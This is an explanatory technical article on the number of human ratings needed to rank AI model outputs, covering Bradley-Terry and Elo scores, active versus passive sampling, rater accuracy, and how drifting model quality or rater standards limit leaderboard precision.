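# How many human ratings it takes to rank AI outputs when ratings are costly and quality drifts

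## The ranking problem and its vocabulary

Ranking by human judgment orders the outputs of AI systems, or the systems themselves, by quality. People read responses from a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt) and rate them or say which they prefer. A statistical procedure then combines many of these judgments into a ranking. Developers use this method because much of what they want from a model, such as a clear explanation or a usable legal memo, can't be checked against an answer key. They train models on the results, and public leaderboards use the results to compare competing products.

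A single rating is weak evidence of which AI output is better, because people disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts from 44 occupations compared AI-written work in their own field with a human expert's. Two graders of the same piece agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. A reliable ranking therefore takes many ratings. The problem is deciding how many, when each rating costs money and both the models and people's standards can change while the ratings come in.

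A rating is any single human judgment of AI output, and an item is anything being ranked.

### Items and ratings

The items may be responses to the same prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic on rankings of this kind. Crowdworkers talked with the assistant, saw two candidate responses at each step, and chose the more helpful one (or, when probing for bad behaviour, the more harmful one). The researchers trained a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, then trained the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scored highly.

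The same team ranked saved versions of the assistant, scoring them by how often crowdworkers preferred one version's responses to another's. It updated both models about once a week and gave crowdworkers the new versions.

The third kind of item is a released model. The best-known ranking of released models comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues built to rank them and describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

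Ranking models differs from ranking responses because raters can judge a model only through its responses. When fifty people compare the same two responses, any disagreement comes from the people. Comparisons between two models usually use a new prompt each time, and the stronger model sometimes writes the weaker answer. One model's win rate over another therefore reflects both differences of opinion and differences between prompts, and it applies only to the kinds of prompts that people sent.

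Ratings are either scores or comparisons. A score is a rater's judgment of one response against a standard they have in mind, such as a mark out of seven or a label of acceptable or unacceptable. In a comparison, the rater only picks the better of two responses. Bai and colleagues note that Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA on scores, whereas they trained their own assistant on comparisons. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for the Arena because it is hard to get so many strangers to apply the same grading rubric.

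A comparison doesn't measure how good either response is, so one of two dreadful responses can still win. The Arena partly makes up for this by letting voters choose "both are bad" as well as a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models this choice with a threshold. In this model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the quality the voter demands, and otherwise picks the better one. A voter who becomes more demanding will choose "both are bad" more often, even if their view of which answer is better hasn't changed.

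Most comparisons are decisive, meaning that the rater picks a winner. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. About 89% of the 20,832 votes collected there were decisive.

### From win rates to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, whose history Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to Zermelo in 1929. It gives each item i one score, u<sub>i</sub>, and derives every win probability from a difference of two scores:

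$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

If two models have scores of 1.24 and 1.00, the difference is 0.24, and the formula gives the first model a 56% chance of winning a comparison. The preference margin δ is the distance between that chance and one half, which here is 0.06. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to both scores would change nothing, and whoever publishes them has to fix the zero point by convention. To estimate the scores from data, a program searches for the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

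Leaderboards usually report scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a lead of Δ points means a win probability of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>), the form that Chen and colleagues use. This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with one unit of Bradley-Terry score equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The 56% win rate therefore corresponds to a lead of about 42 points.

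| Win probability | Preference margin δ | Difference in Bradley-Terry score | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 53% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 42 |
| 64% | 0.14 | 0.58 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 2.20 | 382 |

Gaps on a leaderboard can look larger than they are. In SciArena's January 2026 table, OpenAI's o3 led with 1151 points and Claude Opus 4.1 followed with 1126. That 25-point gap means o3 would win about 54 of every 100 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1, counting each tie as half a win.

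Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the Bradley-Terry model describes them all with 49 free parameters. It can therefore predict the outcome for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C about 92% of the time.

That prediction can be wrong. A may have a weakness that C exposes, and so win only 55% of those comparisons too. Fang and colleagues point out that preferences can even run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no set of scores reproduces them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the method yields no unique, finite scores if the items can be split into two groups that nobody has compared with each other, or into two groups where one has won every comparison against the other.

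The Borda score does without the assumption. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, define it for n items as the chance that an item beats an opponent drawn at random from the others:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

Both scores put the items in the same order when the Bradley-Terry model holds, but they can disagree when it fails, which makes "best" ambiguous. In the example with item C, item A beats each of its rivals 55% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.55. Item B loses narrowly to A but beats C by a wide margin, so its Borda score is 0.675. B therefore ranks first, although A would beat it head to head. Which of them should rank first depends on what the ranking is for, so collecting more ratings won't settle it.

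### What counts as a correct ranking

A team that must release one of several versions needs the best item. Someone drawing up a shortlist for closer testing needs the top k, in any order, while a leaderboard requires the full order. Heckel and colleagues treat all three as the problem of sorting items into groups whose sizes the user sets in advance: one item and the rest, k items and the rest, or n groups of one item each. The order within a group doesn't matter, so the ratings only have to distinguish items in different groups.

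If we treat SciArena's scores as exact, its table shows how much harder it is to rank every model than to name the best one. To name the best, the ratings must separate o3 from Claude Opus 4.1, which o3 beats with a probability of about 54%. The full order also requires separating Claude Opus 4.1 from GPT-5, four points below it, where the win probability is under 51%. Further down, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 are tied at 1006.9. No number of ratings can establish which of two equal items is better, and Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) observe in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* that methods that must distinguish every pair never stop if one pair is exactly even.

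Their solution is to tolerate small errors. The user picks a number ε, and a ranking counts as correct if every item has at least a ½ − ε chance of beating each item placed below it. With ε = 0.05, a ranking may place an item above a rival it beats only 46% of the time, but not above one it beats only 40% of the time. On SciArena, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 could then appear in any order among themselves. The same tolerance applies to finding a single winner, where any item that would win at least 45% of comparisons with the true best is acceptable.

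Even with a large ε, a run of unlucky ratings can make a weak item look strong, so the user also sets a maximum probability of failure, such as 5%. Papers often write δ for this probability, which is unrelated to the preference margin. Sample complexity is the number of ratings a method needs to reach a given goal, within a given error, with at most a given probability of failure. A claim such as "a thousand votes are enough" means little without all three. The number also depends on the items, and rises steeply as their win probabilities approach one half.

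The number of ratings needed also depends on which outputs are compared. Under passive sampling, the organisers choose what people will rate before they see any results. In GDPval, which used a uniform passive plan, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Under active sampling, the organisers use the results so far to choose what to rate next. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses "active" and "adaptive" as synonyms, and treats it as well understood that adaptive sampling typically needs fewer comparisons. Chiang and colleagues describe an active rule for the Arena that picks each pair of models with probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. Pairs with few votes, or with very divided ones, therefore come up more often.

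### Three kinds of drift

These definitions assume that each win probability stays where it is while the ratings come in. It can move for several reasons.

Item drift is a change in the quality of the item being rated. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March, although its name had not changed. Ratings from March then describe a product that users can no longer get. In training, item drift is deliberate. Anthropic's weekly updates, for example, were meant to make the previous week's ratings out of date.

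Rater drift is a change in the standard that people apply to unchanged items. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters chose "both are bad" increasingly often between 2023 and 2024 when judging models whose versions never changed. Rater drift is easily mistaken for item drift, because a worse model or stricter raters would explain a falling approval rate equally well. Distinguishing the two requires items known to be unchanged and raters who don't know which item they are judging.

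Mix drift is a change in which prompts, raters or competing items turn up. It can happen without any change in a model or in a person's standard. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model with good Russian would have gained from that without improving. A new set of rivals can also change a model's rank when the model itself stays the same. In the example of A, B and C, B leads on Borda score only because C is included and loses to it; without C, A comes first.

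Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when the prompts shift and a model also drops out. They used four hypothetical models, one of which, B, beat another, D, 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on a second. Early comparisons came mostly from the first task and later ones mostly from the second. When D left at the halfway point, the final Bradley-Terry ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed to the end, because D's early losses still counted but it missed most of the prompts on which it was stronger. Since the win probabilities were made up, the simulation shows that such a reversal is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

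### What makes a rating expensive

For professional work, the main cost is the rater's time. Grading one piece of work in GDPval for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 based on median wages. They think this estimate is too low because their graders were unusually experienced. By their figures, GPT-5 produced a piece of work for well under a dollar, so grading it cost roughly a hundred times as much as generating it. The uniform plan came to 1,980 comparisons per model, which would cost about $170,000 at $86 each. The actual cost may well have been lower, because graders could rank several pieces of work in one sitting and presumably read faster the second time.

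Requiring expertise adds to the cost by shrinking the pool of possible raters. The first 102 researchers who voted on SciArena each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and completed an hour of training before their first vote. Generating the responses can also be expensive. In SciArena's table, the most expensive model costs more than 500 times as much to run as the cheapest, so the price of a comparison depends on which two models are in it. A rule for choosing pairs that often selects two expensive models may reduce the number of votes needed but increase the total cost.

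Chatbot Arena does not pay its voters. It attracts them with free access to models, which it pays to run, but it is short of votes. Chiang and colleagues reported one to two thousand votes a day in early 2024, for more than fifty models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so votes spread evenly would come to about one per pair per day. At that rate, collecting even a few hundred votes on a close pair would take months, and new models were arriving every few months.

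## Mathematical limits when quality stays fixed

If neither the items nor the raters change while the votes come in, a short calculation gives how many votes it takes to rank a pair. Most results on longer rankings build on this calculation.

### Two items

Suppose that item A beats item B with probability ½ + δ, and that m people compare them independently, with no ties. On average, A gets m(½ + δ) wins and m(½ − δ) losses, a lead of 2mδ votes. The actual lead varies around this average with a standard deviation of about √m. The ratio of the expected lead to its standard deviation is therefore about 2δ√m. If δ is half as large, it takes four times as many votes to keep this ratio the same, so the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/δ².

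If the better item wins each vote with 56% probability, its expected lead after 100 votes is 12, with a standard deviation of about 10. The weaker item would be ahead about one time in ten.

How many votes are enough depends on how sure the user wants to be. A common standard in statistics is a 5% two-sided test with 90% power. If the items are equal, such a test wrongly declares a winner 5% of the time, and if they differ by δ, it has a 90% chance of detecting the better one. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time, so the test declares a winner only when one item leads by more than 1.96√m votes. The same quantity lands more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10% of the time, so the expected lead has to clear the threshold by another 1.28√m:

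$$2m\delta = (1.96 + 1.28)\sqrt{m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

For a 56% win rate, δ is 0.06 and the formula gives about 730 decisive comparisons. A lead of 10 Elo points means a win rate of 51.4%, and the formula gives about 12,700. If each comparison cost the $86 that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate for a first expert grading, ranking the 56% pair would cost about $63,000 and ranking the 10-point pair about $1.1 million. If 11% of votes are ties, as on SciArena, it takes about 820 votes to get 730 decisive ones.

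| Win probability | Elo gap | Comparisons for a 5% test with 90% power | Comparisons for a 95% chance that the better item leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 | 6,800 |
| 51.4% | 10 | 12,700 | 3,300 |
| 53% | 21 | 2,900 | 750 |
| 56% | 42 | 730 | 190 |
| 64% | 100 | 130 | 35 |

The last column is for a user who must choose one of the two items, such as a team with a release date. They can pick whichever item is ahead. For a 95% chance that this is the better one, the expected lead only has to reach 1.645√m, which takes 0.68/δ² votes. That is about a quarter as many votes as in the other column, because the user gives up the option of concluding that the votes are inconclusive. Both columns scale as 1/δ².

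Raising confidence takes fewer extra comparisons than detecting a smaller margin. Heckel and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the probability that the better item fails to lead after m comparisons is at most e<sup>−2mδ²</sup>. Under that bound, cutting the permitted error from 5% to 0.5% takes about 1.8 times as many comparisons, whereas halving the margin δ takes four times as many.

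The formula needs a value for δ, which nobody knows beforehand. One option is to use the smallest margin that would matter in practice. Another is to check the votes as they arrive and stop once the lead is convincing, but this requires a stricter threshold. With unlimited votes, someone who checks the 1.96√m threshold after every vote is certain to declare a winner eventually, even between two equal items. Heckel and colleagues' stopping rule avoids this by widening its margin of error to allow for repeated checks. This multiplies the number of votes in their bound by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/gap, which barely changes over the range in the table.

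### Many items

With more than two items, the cost also depends on the goal and on how the scores are spread out. Heckel and colleagues work with Borda scores, written τ<sub>1</sub> for the best item down to τ<sub>n</sub> for the worst. To find the top k, the ratings have to separate item k from item k + 1, and the gap between those two scores governs the cost of passive sampling. If every item takes part in equally many comparisons, then all of them get as many as the two at the boundary need. For randomly drawn pairs, the total is of the order of

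$$\frac{n \log n}{(\tau_k - \tau_{k+1})^2}$$

and earlier work by two members of the team showed that no passive scheme can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

An active method can stop sampling an item once its group is clear. In each round, Heckel and colleagues' algorithm compares every undecided item with a random opponent and updates that item's share of wins. Around each share it keeps an interval of uncertainty that narrows as the rounds go by. Once an item's share is safely above that of the candidate just outside the top k, the algorithm puts the item in the top group and spends no more rounds on it. It rejects weak items in the same way. Each item then costs only what its own distance from the boundary requires, and the total, up to constants and logarithms, is

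$$\sum_{i \le k} \frac{1}{(\tau_i - \tau_{k+1})^2} + \sum_{i > k} \frac{1}{(\tau_k - \tau_i)^2}$$

If five models have Borda scores of 0.70, 0.60, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.20 and we want the top two, the boundary lies between 0.60 and 0.52. The gap is 0.08, and 1/0.08² is about 156. Passive sampling collects that many votes on each of the five models, or about 780 in total. Active sampling collects 156 on each of the two models at the boundary, but only 69 on the fourth, 31 on the first and 6 on the last, or about 420 in total. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so a real campaign would need more votes than either total, but they are useful for comparing plans and goals.

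| Goal for the same five models | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best model | 500 | 260 |
| Find the top two | 780 | 420 |
| Put all five in order | 3,100 | 1,500 |

Ranking all five models takes the most ratings because the third and fourth are only 0.04 apart. Under passive sampling, that close pair determines how many ratings all five models need.

Active sampling roughly halves the number of ratings needed here. The saving grows when there are many items and most are far from the boundary. Heckel and colleagues point out that if neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, the number of ratings grows as n³ with passive sampling and as n² with active sampling, ignoring logarithms. For finding the top ten of fifty models spaced 0.01 apart, the passive and active formulas give 500,000 and about 32,000, a ratio of nearly 16. The saving disappears if the top group all share one score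 and the remaining items all share another, because every item is then equally close to the boundary. Active sampling therefore helps much more on a leaderboard with a long tail of weak models than in a contest among a few near-equal leaders.

Other active methods can't do much better. Heckel and colleagues prove that any method that is reliable across a broad class of problems needs, on average, at least on the order of the same sum of comparisons. Their proof covers problems with close contests, where every win probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8.

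### What the Bradley-Terry form adds

Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. This holds even though the model uses a vote on one pair as evidence about others. Their lower bound contains the same sum of inverse squared gaps as before, and it applies even to a method that knows the exact curve from scores to win probabilities. They also show that for any achievable set of Borda scores there is a Bradley-Terry model with exactly those scores, so assuming the model doesn't rule out the hard cases.

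The assumption-free algorithm compares each item with random opponents and estimates one Borda score per item, rather than a separate win probability for each pair. With fifty items, that means fifty scores, about as many parameters as the Bradley-Terry model has. Most of the votes go to distinguishing items with nearly equal scores, and knowing the shape of the curve that relates quality to win probability doesn't make people any less divided about those items.

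The exception is when items differ so much in quality that the better one almost always wins. Ranking then becomes ordinary sorting, where a single comparison settles a pair and the order of other pairs can be inferred. Sorting methods find the best of n items in about n log n comparisons, while the assumption-free algorithm takes about n² log n. When Heckel and colleagues simulated the search for the best of ten items, two methods designed for Bradley-Terry-like data needed fewer comparisons than theirs only when the largest win probability was close to 1.

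The simulations also tested data that did not fit the model. When the researchers replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, the two specialised methods failed often, while the assumption-free one kept working. The team acknowledges that the specialised methods were not built for such data, but human preferences may not fit the model either.

A limit of "at most a logarithmic factor" still allows savings that a paying customer would notice. The proof does not specify constant factors, so a method that used half as many votes would not contradict it.

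The Bradley-Terry model also has a practical advantage that these bounds don't measure. A plain win share estimates an item's Borda score only if its opponents are a fair sample of the other items, whereas the Bradley-Terry model can use any available pairs that link all the items. Fang and colleagues survey results showing that the estimated scores of all items can be accurate even if people compare only a small random share of the pairs, of the order of log n/n. For fifty items, that is about 8%, or some 96 of the 1,225 pairs, though each of those pairs still needs enough votes.

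### Tolerating small errors, and showing several items at once

Falahatgar and colleagues measure their tolerance for misordering near-equal items in win probabilities. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) measures it in quality. In its model, each item has a fixed utility, a number for how good it is. A person perceives each utility with some random noise and ranks the items by what they perceive. The noise may follow any distribution in a single-peaked family that includes the normal and the logistic, with a variance of at most V. A ranking is ε-accurate if every pair it puts in the wrong order differs by less than ε in utility.

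When each observation is one person's complete ordering of all k items, the number of orderings required is on the order of V/ε² times a logarithm, where V is the noise variance and ε is the tolerance. A proven lower bound matches this in the hardest cases. This is the 1/δ² law in different units, because a small utility gap ε produces a preference margin at least proportional to ε/√V. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of orderings required, and doubling the noise variance doubles it.

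This bound depends on the number of items only through its logarithm, because every observation includes every item. But counting orderings hides how much work each one takes. An ordering of ten items contains the outcomes of 45 pairs, and someone who reads and ranks ten legal memos does far more work than someone who compares two.

Alovisetti and colleagues show that if people name only the best item, the number of observations needed for a full ranking rises to the order of V/(P<sub>min</sub>ε²), where P<sub>min</sub> is the chance that people name the least popular item as the best. With k items, that chance can't exceed 1/k, so for ten items the bound is at least ten times as high, and it can be much higher.

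The extra ratings are needed to order the responses at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose that ten responses have Bradley-Terry scores half a unit apart and that 1,000 people each see all ten. If they name only their favourite, the weakest response wins about 4 times and the next weakest about 7 times, so only about a dozen of the 1,000 observations directly help to order those two. If the same people rank all ten responses, all 1,000 compare the weakest two, and about 62% put them in the right order.

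An earlier analysis by Saha and Gopalan found that winner-only data required far fewer ratings, on the order of k/ε². Alovisetti and colleagues trace the difference to the definition of an error. Saha and Gopalan measured quality on an exponential scale, where all weak items score close to zero, so swapping two of them hardly counts as a mistake. That definition suits someone who cares only about the top items. In the example above, the strongest response wins about 40% of the time, so votes for a favourite provide plenty of information about the top of the list. For someone who needs the whole order, asking only for winners is worthwhile only if naming one takes a small fraction of the time that a full ordering does.

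### Scores against comparisons

Raters differ in how strict they are, which makes it harder to rank items from individual scores, even though these seem more efficient to collect because each rater gives only n scores for n items. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) isolates this problem under deliberately favourable assumptions. All raters agree on the true order of the items and make no mistakes. Each rater approves an item only if its quality is above a private threshold, which the organisers don't know in advance.

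In this model, a rater distinguishes two items only if the rater's threshold falls between them, and otherwise approves both or rejects both. The first rater can divide the items into two groups, and each later rater can split at most one existing group. Progress slows because the items still grouped together are close in quality, so few thresholds fall between them. If the items' qualities are random, the expected number of raters needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, however few items there are, because some pair may be arbitrarily close.

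Villemaud and colleagues therefore aim for a nearly perfect ranking, in which the displacements of all items from their true ranks add up to a small constant. This takes on the order of n² raters, whereas error-free raters could sort the same items with about n log n comparisons. For fifty items, n² is 2,500 raters, each giving at least one score, while sorting takes roughly 280 comparisons. With 2,500 raters, the formula puts the worst-case total displacement at about two places, equivalent to one swap of neighbours. Fifty raters would leave each item within a place or two of its true rank on average, so scores work well for a rough ranking but are at a disadvantage when the ranking has to be fine.

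These numbers fall when the scale has more levels, because each rater then has more thresholds. The team shows that a scale of k levels divides the number of raters needed by k − 1, or by six for a seven-point scale. The numbers rise when the items are poorly matched to the raters' thresholds. If the thresholds were spread evenly over the whole range of quality but nearly all the items lay in the top quarter, ranking them would take about four times as many raters. The same problem arises when people label good responses as acceptable or unacceptable and nearly all of them pass.

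The result is a particular problem for small panels. Three experts who label every response as acceptable or not can't sort the responses into more than four groups, however many they label. But this way of judging scores against comparisons isn't entirely fair, because the model assumes every comparison is correct, and real comparisons become unreliable when items are nearly equal. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise to make ranking from scores harder too, but they don't work out how the two methods compare when both are noisy. Their argument also depends on coarse scales. They cite work by Wang and Shah in which scores on a continuous scale can outperform comparisons.

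### Binary and graded comparisons

In a graded comparison, a rater says which response is better and by how much. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, show that the extra detail can make the ranking worse. They compare the simplest way of combining the grades, which is to add up one point for "slightly better", two for "better" and so on, with discarding the grades and counting wins. With enough votes, counting wins puts two items in the right order more often, and the same holds for a longer ranking.

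This is because in their model, the gap in quality between two items affects which one wins, but once the winner is known, the strength of the stated preference doesn't depend on the gap. Adding up points therefore adds noise to the total without adding information about the gap. Xu and colleagues simulated a scale with four strengths on each side, using two patterns of answers. For close items, their formulas imply that adding up points takes 22% more comparisons than counting wins under one pattern and 28% more under the other.

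Whether this applies to real raters depends on that feature of the model. If people say "much better" more often when the gap is large, the grades carry information and may be worth keeping. Even within the model, the damage comes from adding up the points. Fitting the correct model to the graded answers would show that the grades don't matter, and collecting them would waste only the raters' time. The result is a good reason to check whether grades predict anything before giving them weight.

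### Raters of unequal accuracy

*Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) drops the earlier assumption that raters are interchangeable. In its model, there is one true order, and rater u picks the better of any two items with probability ½ + Δ<sub>u</sub>. If the organisers choose a rater at random for each vote and treat all votes alike, this is equivalent to using a single rater whose Δ is the group's average.

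The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of that average, so including weak raters can raise it sharply. If three of nine raters are right 90% of the time and the other six are right 55% of the time, the average Δ is 0.17, compared with 0.40 for the three good raters. A ranking from raters chosen at random from the nine would take nearly six times as many votes as one from the good raters alone.

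The organisers don't know at the start which raters are good, and they have no answer key to test them with. Wu and colleagues' algorithm builds one as it ranks. It inserts items into a sorted list one at a time, collecting votes until it can place each one with confidence. It then checks the raters' earlier votes against the settled order and drops any rater who is clearly less accurate than another. In simulations with nine raters, three of them accurate, and between 10 and 100 items, it needed almost as few votes as a method given the best rater from the start. A simpler method, which first used votes to find a good rater and then relied only on that person, could need more votes than ignoring the differences between raters, for instance when no rater stood out.

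The method suits small panels. It drops no raters until the total number of votes reaches a threshold that grows with the square of the number of raters. At a 5% failure rate, the threshold is about 1,200 votes for nine raters and ten items, and about 230,000 for a hundred raters and fifty items. The guarantee of near-best performance requires the number of raters to be small compared with the square root of the number of items. A public website where thousands of people each vote a few times has far too many raters to meet that condition.

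The model treats disagreement as error and assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every pair, however close the two responses are in quality. But people may disagree about AI responses because they want different things. If so, removing raters who disagree with the majority would make the votes more consistent by changing whose preferences the ranking represents.

### Independence and fixed quality

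Nearly all of these bounds assume that votes are independent, which is plausible when different people judge different prompts. The assumption fails when several people judge the same prompt and the ranking is of models, because a prompt that happens to suit one model shifts all of those votes in its favour. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If c people vote on each prompt and any two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then m votes carry only as much information as m/(1 + (c − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five people per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the 730 votes for a 56% pair would be equivalent to about 400 independent votes, so the organisers would need about 1,300. The 0.2 is illustrative, but any positive correlation raises the number needed. Even a thousand votes on one prompt would show almost nothing about which model is better in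 general, although they would show very precisely which of two responses people prefer.

Fang and colleagues note that the usual statistical analysis of comparison data also assumes that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to their quality. In real data the two can be linked, and active sampling links them deliberately by choosing pairs based on earlier results. The bounds for Heckel and colleagues' algorithm allow for this, but they still require each new vote to be an independent draw with an unchanged win probability.

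That last condition, fixed quality, matters most for AI systems. If the win probabilities never change, an old vote is as informative as a new one, and enough votes will eventually rank any pair that isn't exactly even. At Chatbot Arena's early rate, with votes spread evenly at about one per pair per day, collecting 730 direct comparisons of a pair would take two years. Ranking a pair 10 Elo points apart would take almost 35 years.

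## Mathematical limits when quality drifts

Over two years of voting, the models, the prompts and the voters' standards are all likely to change. Votes from last spring fairly sample the win probability at that time, but as estimates of today's they are biased, meaning consistently too high or too low. Adding more votes of the same age makes the estimate look more certain without correcting that bias.

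Suppose item A's chance of beating item B climbs steadily from 45% to 55% while 10,000 people vote. By the end, A has a 55% chance of winning, but it has won only about 50% of all the votes, so the two items look evenly matched. The standard error of that estimate is half a percentage point, which puts it ten standard errors below A's current chance of winning.

### How much of the past to use

The obvious remedy is to use only recent votes, but a short record is noisy. For one pair, a simple calculation finds the best compromise. Let the win probability move by L with every vote, always in the same direction, and let the estimate be A's share of wins over the last w votes. Noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(4w), the variance of a share of wins when the pair is close to even. The votes in the window are on average about w/2 votes old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by Lw/2.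 The total is

$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{1}{4w} + \frac{L^2w^2}{4}$$

Lengthening the window by one vote lowers the first term by 1/(4w²) and raises the second by L²w/2. The two effects cancel when w³ = 1/(2L²), which gives the best window.

If L is 0.0001, the win probability takes 100 votes to move by one percentage point. The best window is then 368 votes, and the typical error is 3.2 percentage points. Noise contributes 2.6 points and lag contributes 1.8, and their squares add to give the square of the typical error. Collecting votes for longer at the same pace doesn't reduce the error, because votes older than the window are out of date. It is the same after 100,000 votes as after 500.

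Only collecting votes faster helps. The smallest typical error is about 0.69 × L<sup>1/3</sup>, where L is the drift per day divided by the votes per day, so halving the error takes eight times as many votes per day. If votes in the example came in ten times as fast, the best window would be about 1,700 votes and the typical error 1.5 points.

This floor comes from averaging the votes. Someone who knew the drift was perfectly steady could avoid it by fitting a straight line through all the votes and extending it to today. But real drift can stop or reverse, and then the line overshoots.

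Another limit applies to every method, however it treats old votes. Suppose that the win probability can move by up to L per vote in either direction, and that A and B were exactly even until recently. In one possible history, A's win probability then rose by L per vote to ½ + δ. In the other, it fell by L per vote to ½ − δ. The win probabilities differ between the histories only over the last δ/L votes, and they hardly differ for the earliest of those. Together, these votes separate the histories by √(16δ³/(3L)) standard deviations. Telling them apart with 95% reliability requires about 3.3 standard deviations, so δ³ must be at least 2.03 × L. At L = 0.0001, the smallest margin that meets this condition is 0.059. A pair at 56% is therefore about the closest that any method could reliably put in order at that drift.

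A plain window comes near this limit. For deciding which item is ahead, the best window length is 2δ/(3L) votes. At that length, δ³ must be at least 2.28 × L, about 12% more than the theoretical minimum. The organisers need 2.25 times as many votes as they would if quality were fixed, and they have to collect them before the win probability can move by two thirds of the margin. The table applies this to a win probability that can move by one percentage point a month, a speed chosen only for illustration.

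| Current win probability | Votes needed at fixed quality | Votes needed with drift | Time allowed | Votes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6,800 | 15,200 | 20 days | 23,000 |
| 51.4% | 3,300 | 7,400 | 1 month | 7,700 |
| 53% | 750 | 1,700 | 2 months | 850 |
| 56% | 190 | 420 | 4 months | 110 |
| 64% | 35 | 78 | 9 months | 8 |

The total number of votes needed grows as 1/δ² when quality is fixed, and organisers can collect them over any period, but when quality drifts they must collect votes at a minimum rate, which grows as 1/δ³. At this speed of drift, Chatbot Arena's early pace of about one vote per pair per day would have been enough only for pairs where the better model won at least 59% of the time.

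### Fitting scores that move

That figure counts only direct votes on a pair. A leaderboard can also use votes on other pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model does. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) extends that model to scores that change over time. To rank the items at time t, the method weights each vote by how far its date is from t. The weights follow a curve called a kernel, often bell-shaped, whose width h controls how much votes far from t count. The method then adds up each item's weighted wins over every other item and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the totals. Repeating this for other values of t shows how each item's score changes over time.

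The weights also handle gaps in the votes. An ordinary fit requires votes that link all the models, and a single week may not provide them. A bell-shaped kernel never reaches zero, so votes from every week carry some weight, and a model that received no votes this week still gets a score from its earlier and later ones.

For their error bound, Bong and colleagues assume that no win probability changes faster than some fixed speed. If there are N items and at least T votes on every pair over the whole period, the error in the scores is of the order of

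$$\left(\frac{\log N}{NT}\right)^{1/3} \text{ with drift,} \qquad \left(\frac{\log N}{NT}\right)^{1/2} \text{ without it}$$

when votes are spread evenly over the pairs. Halving the error takes eight times as many votes in the same period with drift and four times as many without, in line with the calculation for one pair. The N in the denominator is the benefit of pooling. Each item meets N − 1 opponents, so its score draws on far more votes than any single pair receives.

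The bound also includes a term for uneven pairing that does not shrink with more votes. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a platform that deliberately shows some pairs more often than others, as in active sampling. Bong and colleagues say the effect on accuracy has to be assessed case by case.

In a simulation with 50 items and 50 dates, Bong and colleagues generated one vote per pair per date from a drifting Bradley-Terry model. Their method's estimated ranks were off by 2.3 places on average, compared with 3.75 for a separate Bradley-Terry fit at each date. When the data came from win probabilities that did not follow the model, the average errors were 5.5 and 10.7 places, respectively. Since each separate fit used only one date's votes, these gains come from using votes from other dates. The simulation doesn't measure how much larger the errors would be if all dates were pooled equally,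 which ignores drift.

Organisers rarely know how fast the win probabilities change, so they have to estimate a good width h from the votes. Bong and colleagues leave out one vote at a time, predict it from the others, and keep the width that predicts best. The votes give little information for this choice, because the outcome of a single vote between similar items is mostly chance. In the first simulation, the time-weighted fit and the separate fits both mispredicted 37% of left-out votes, although their rankings differed greatly in accuracy.

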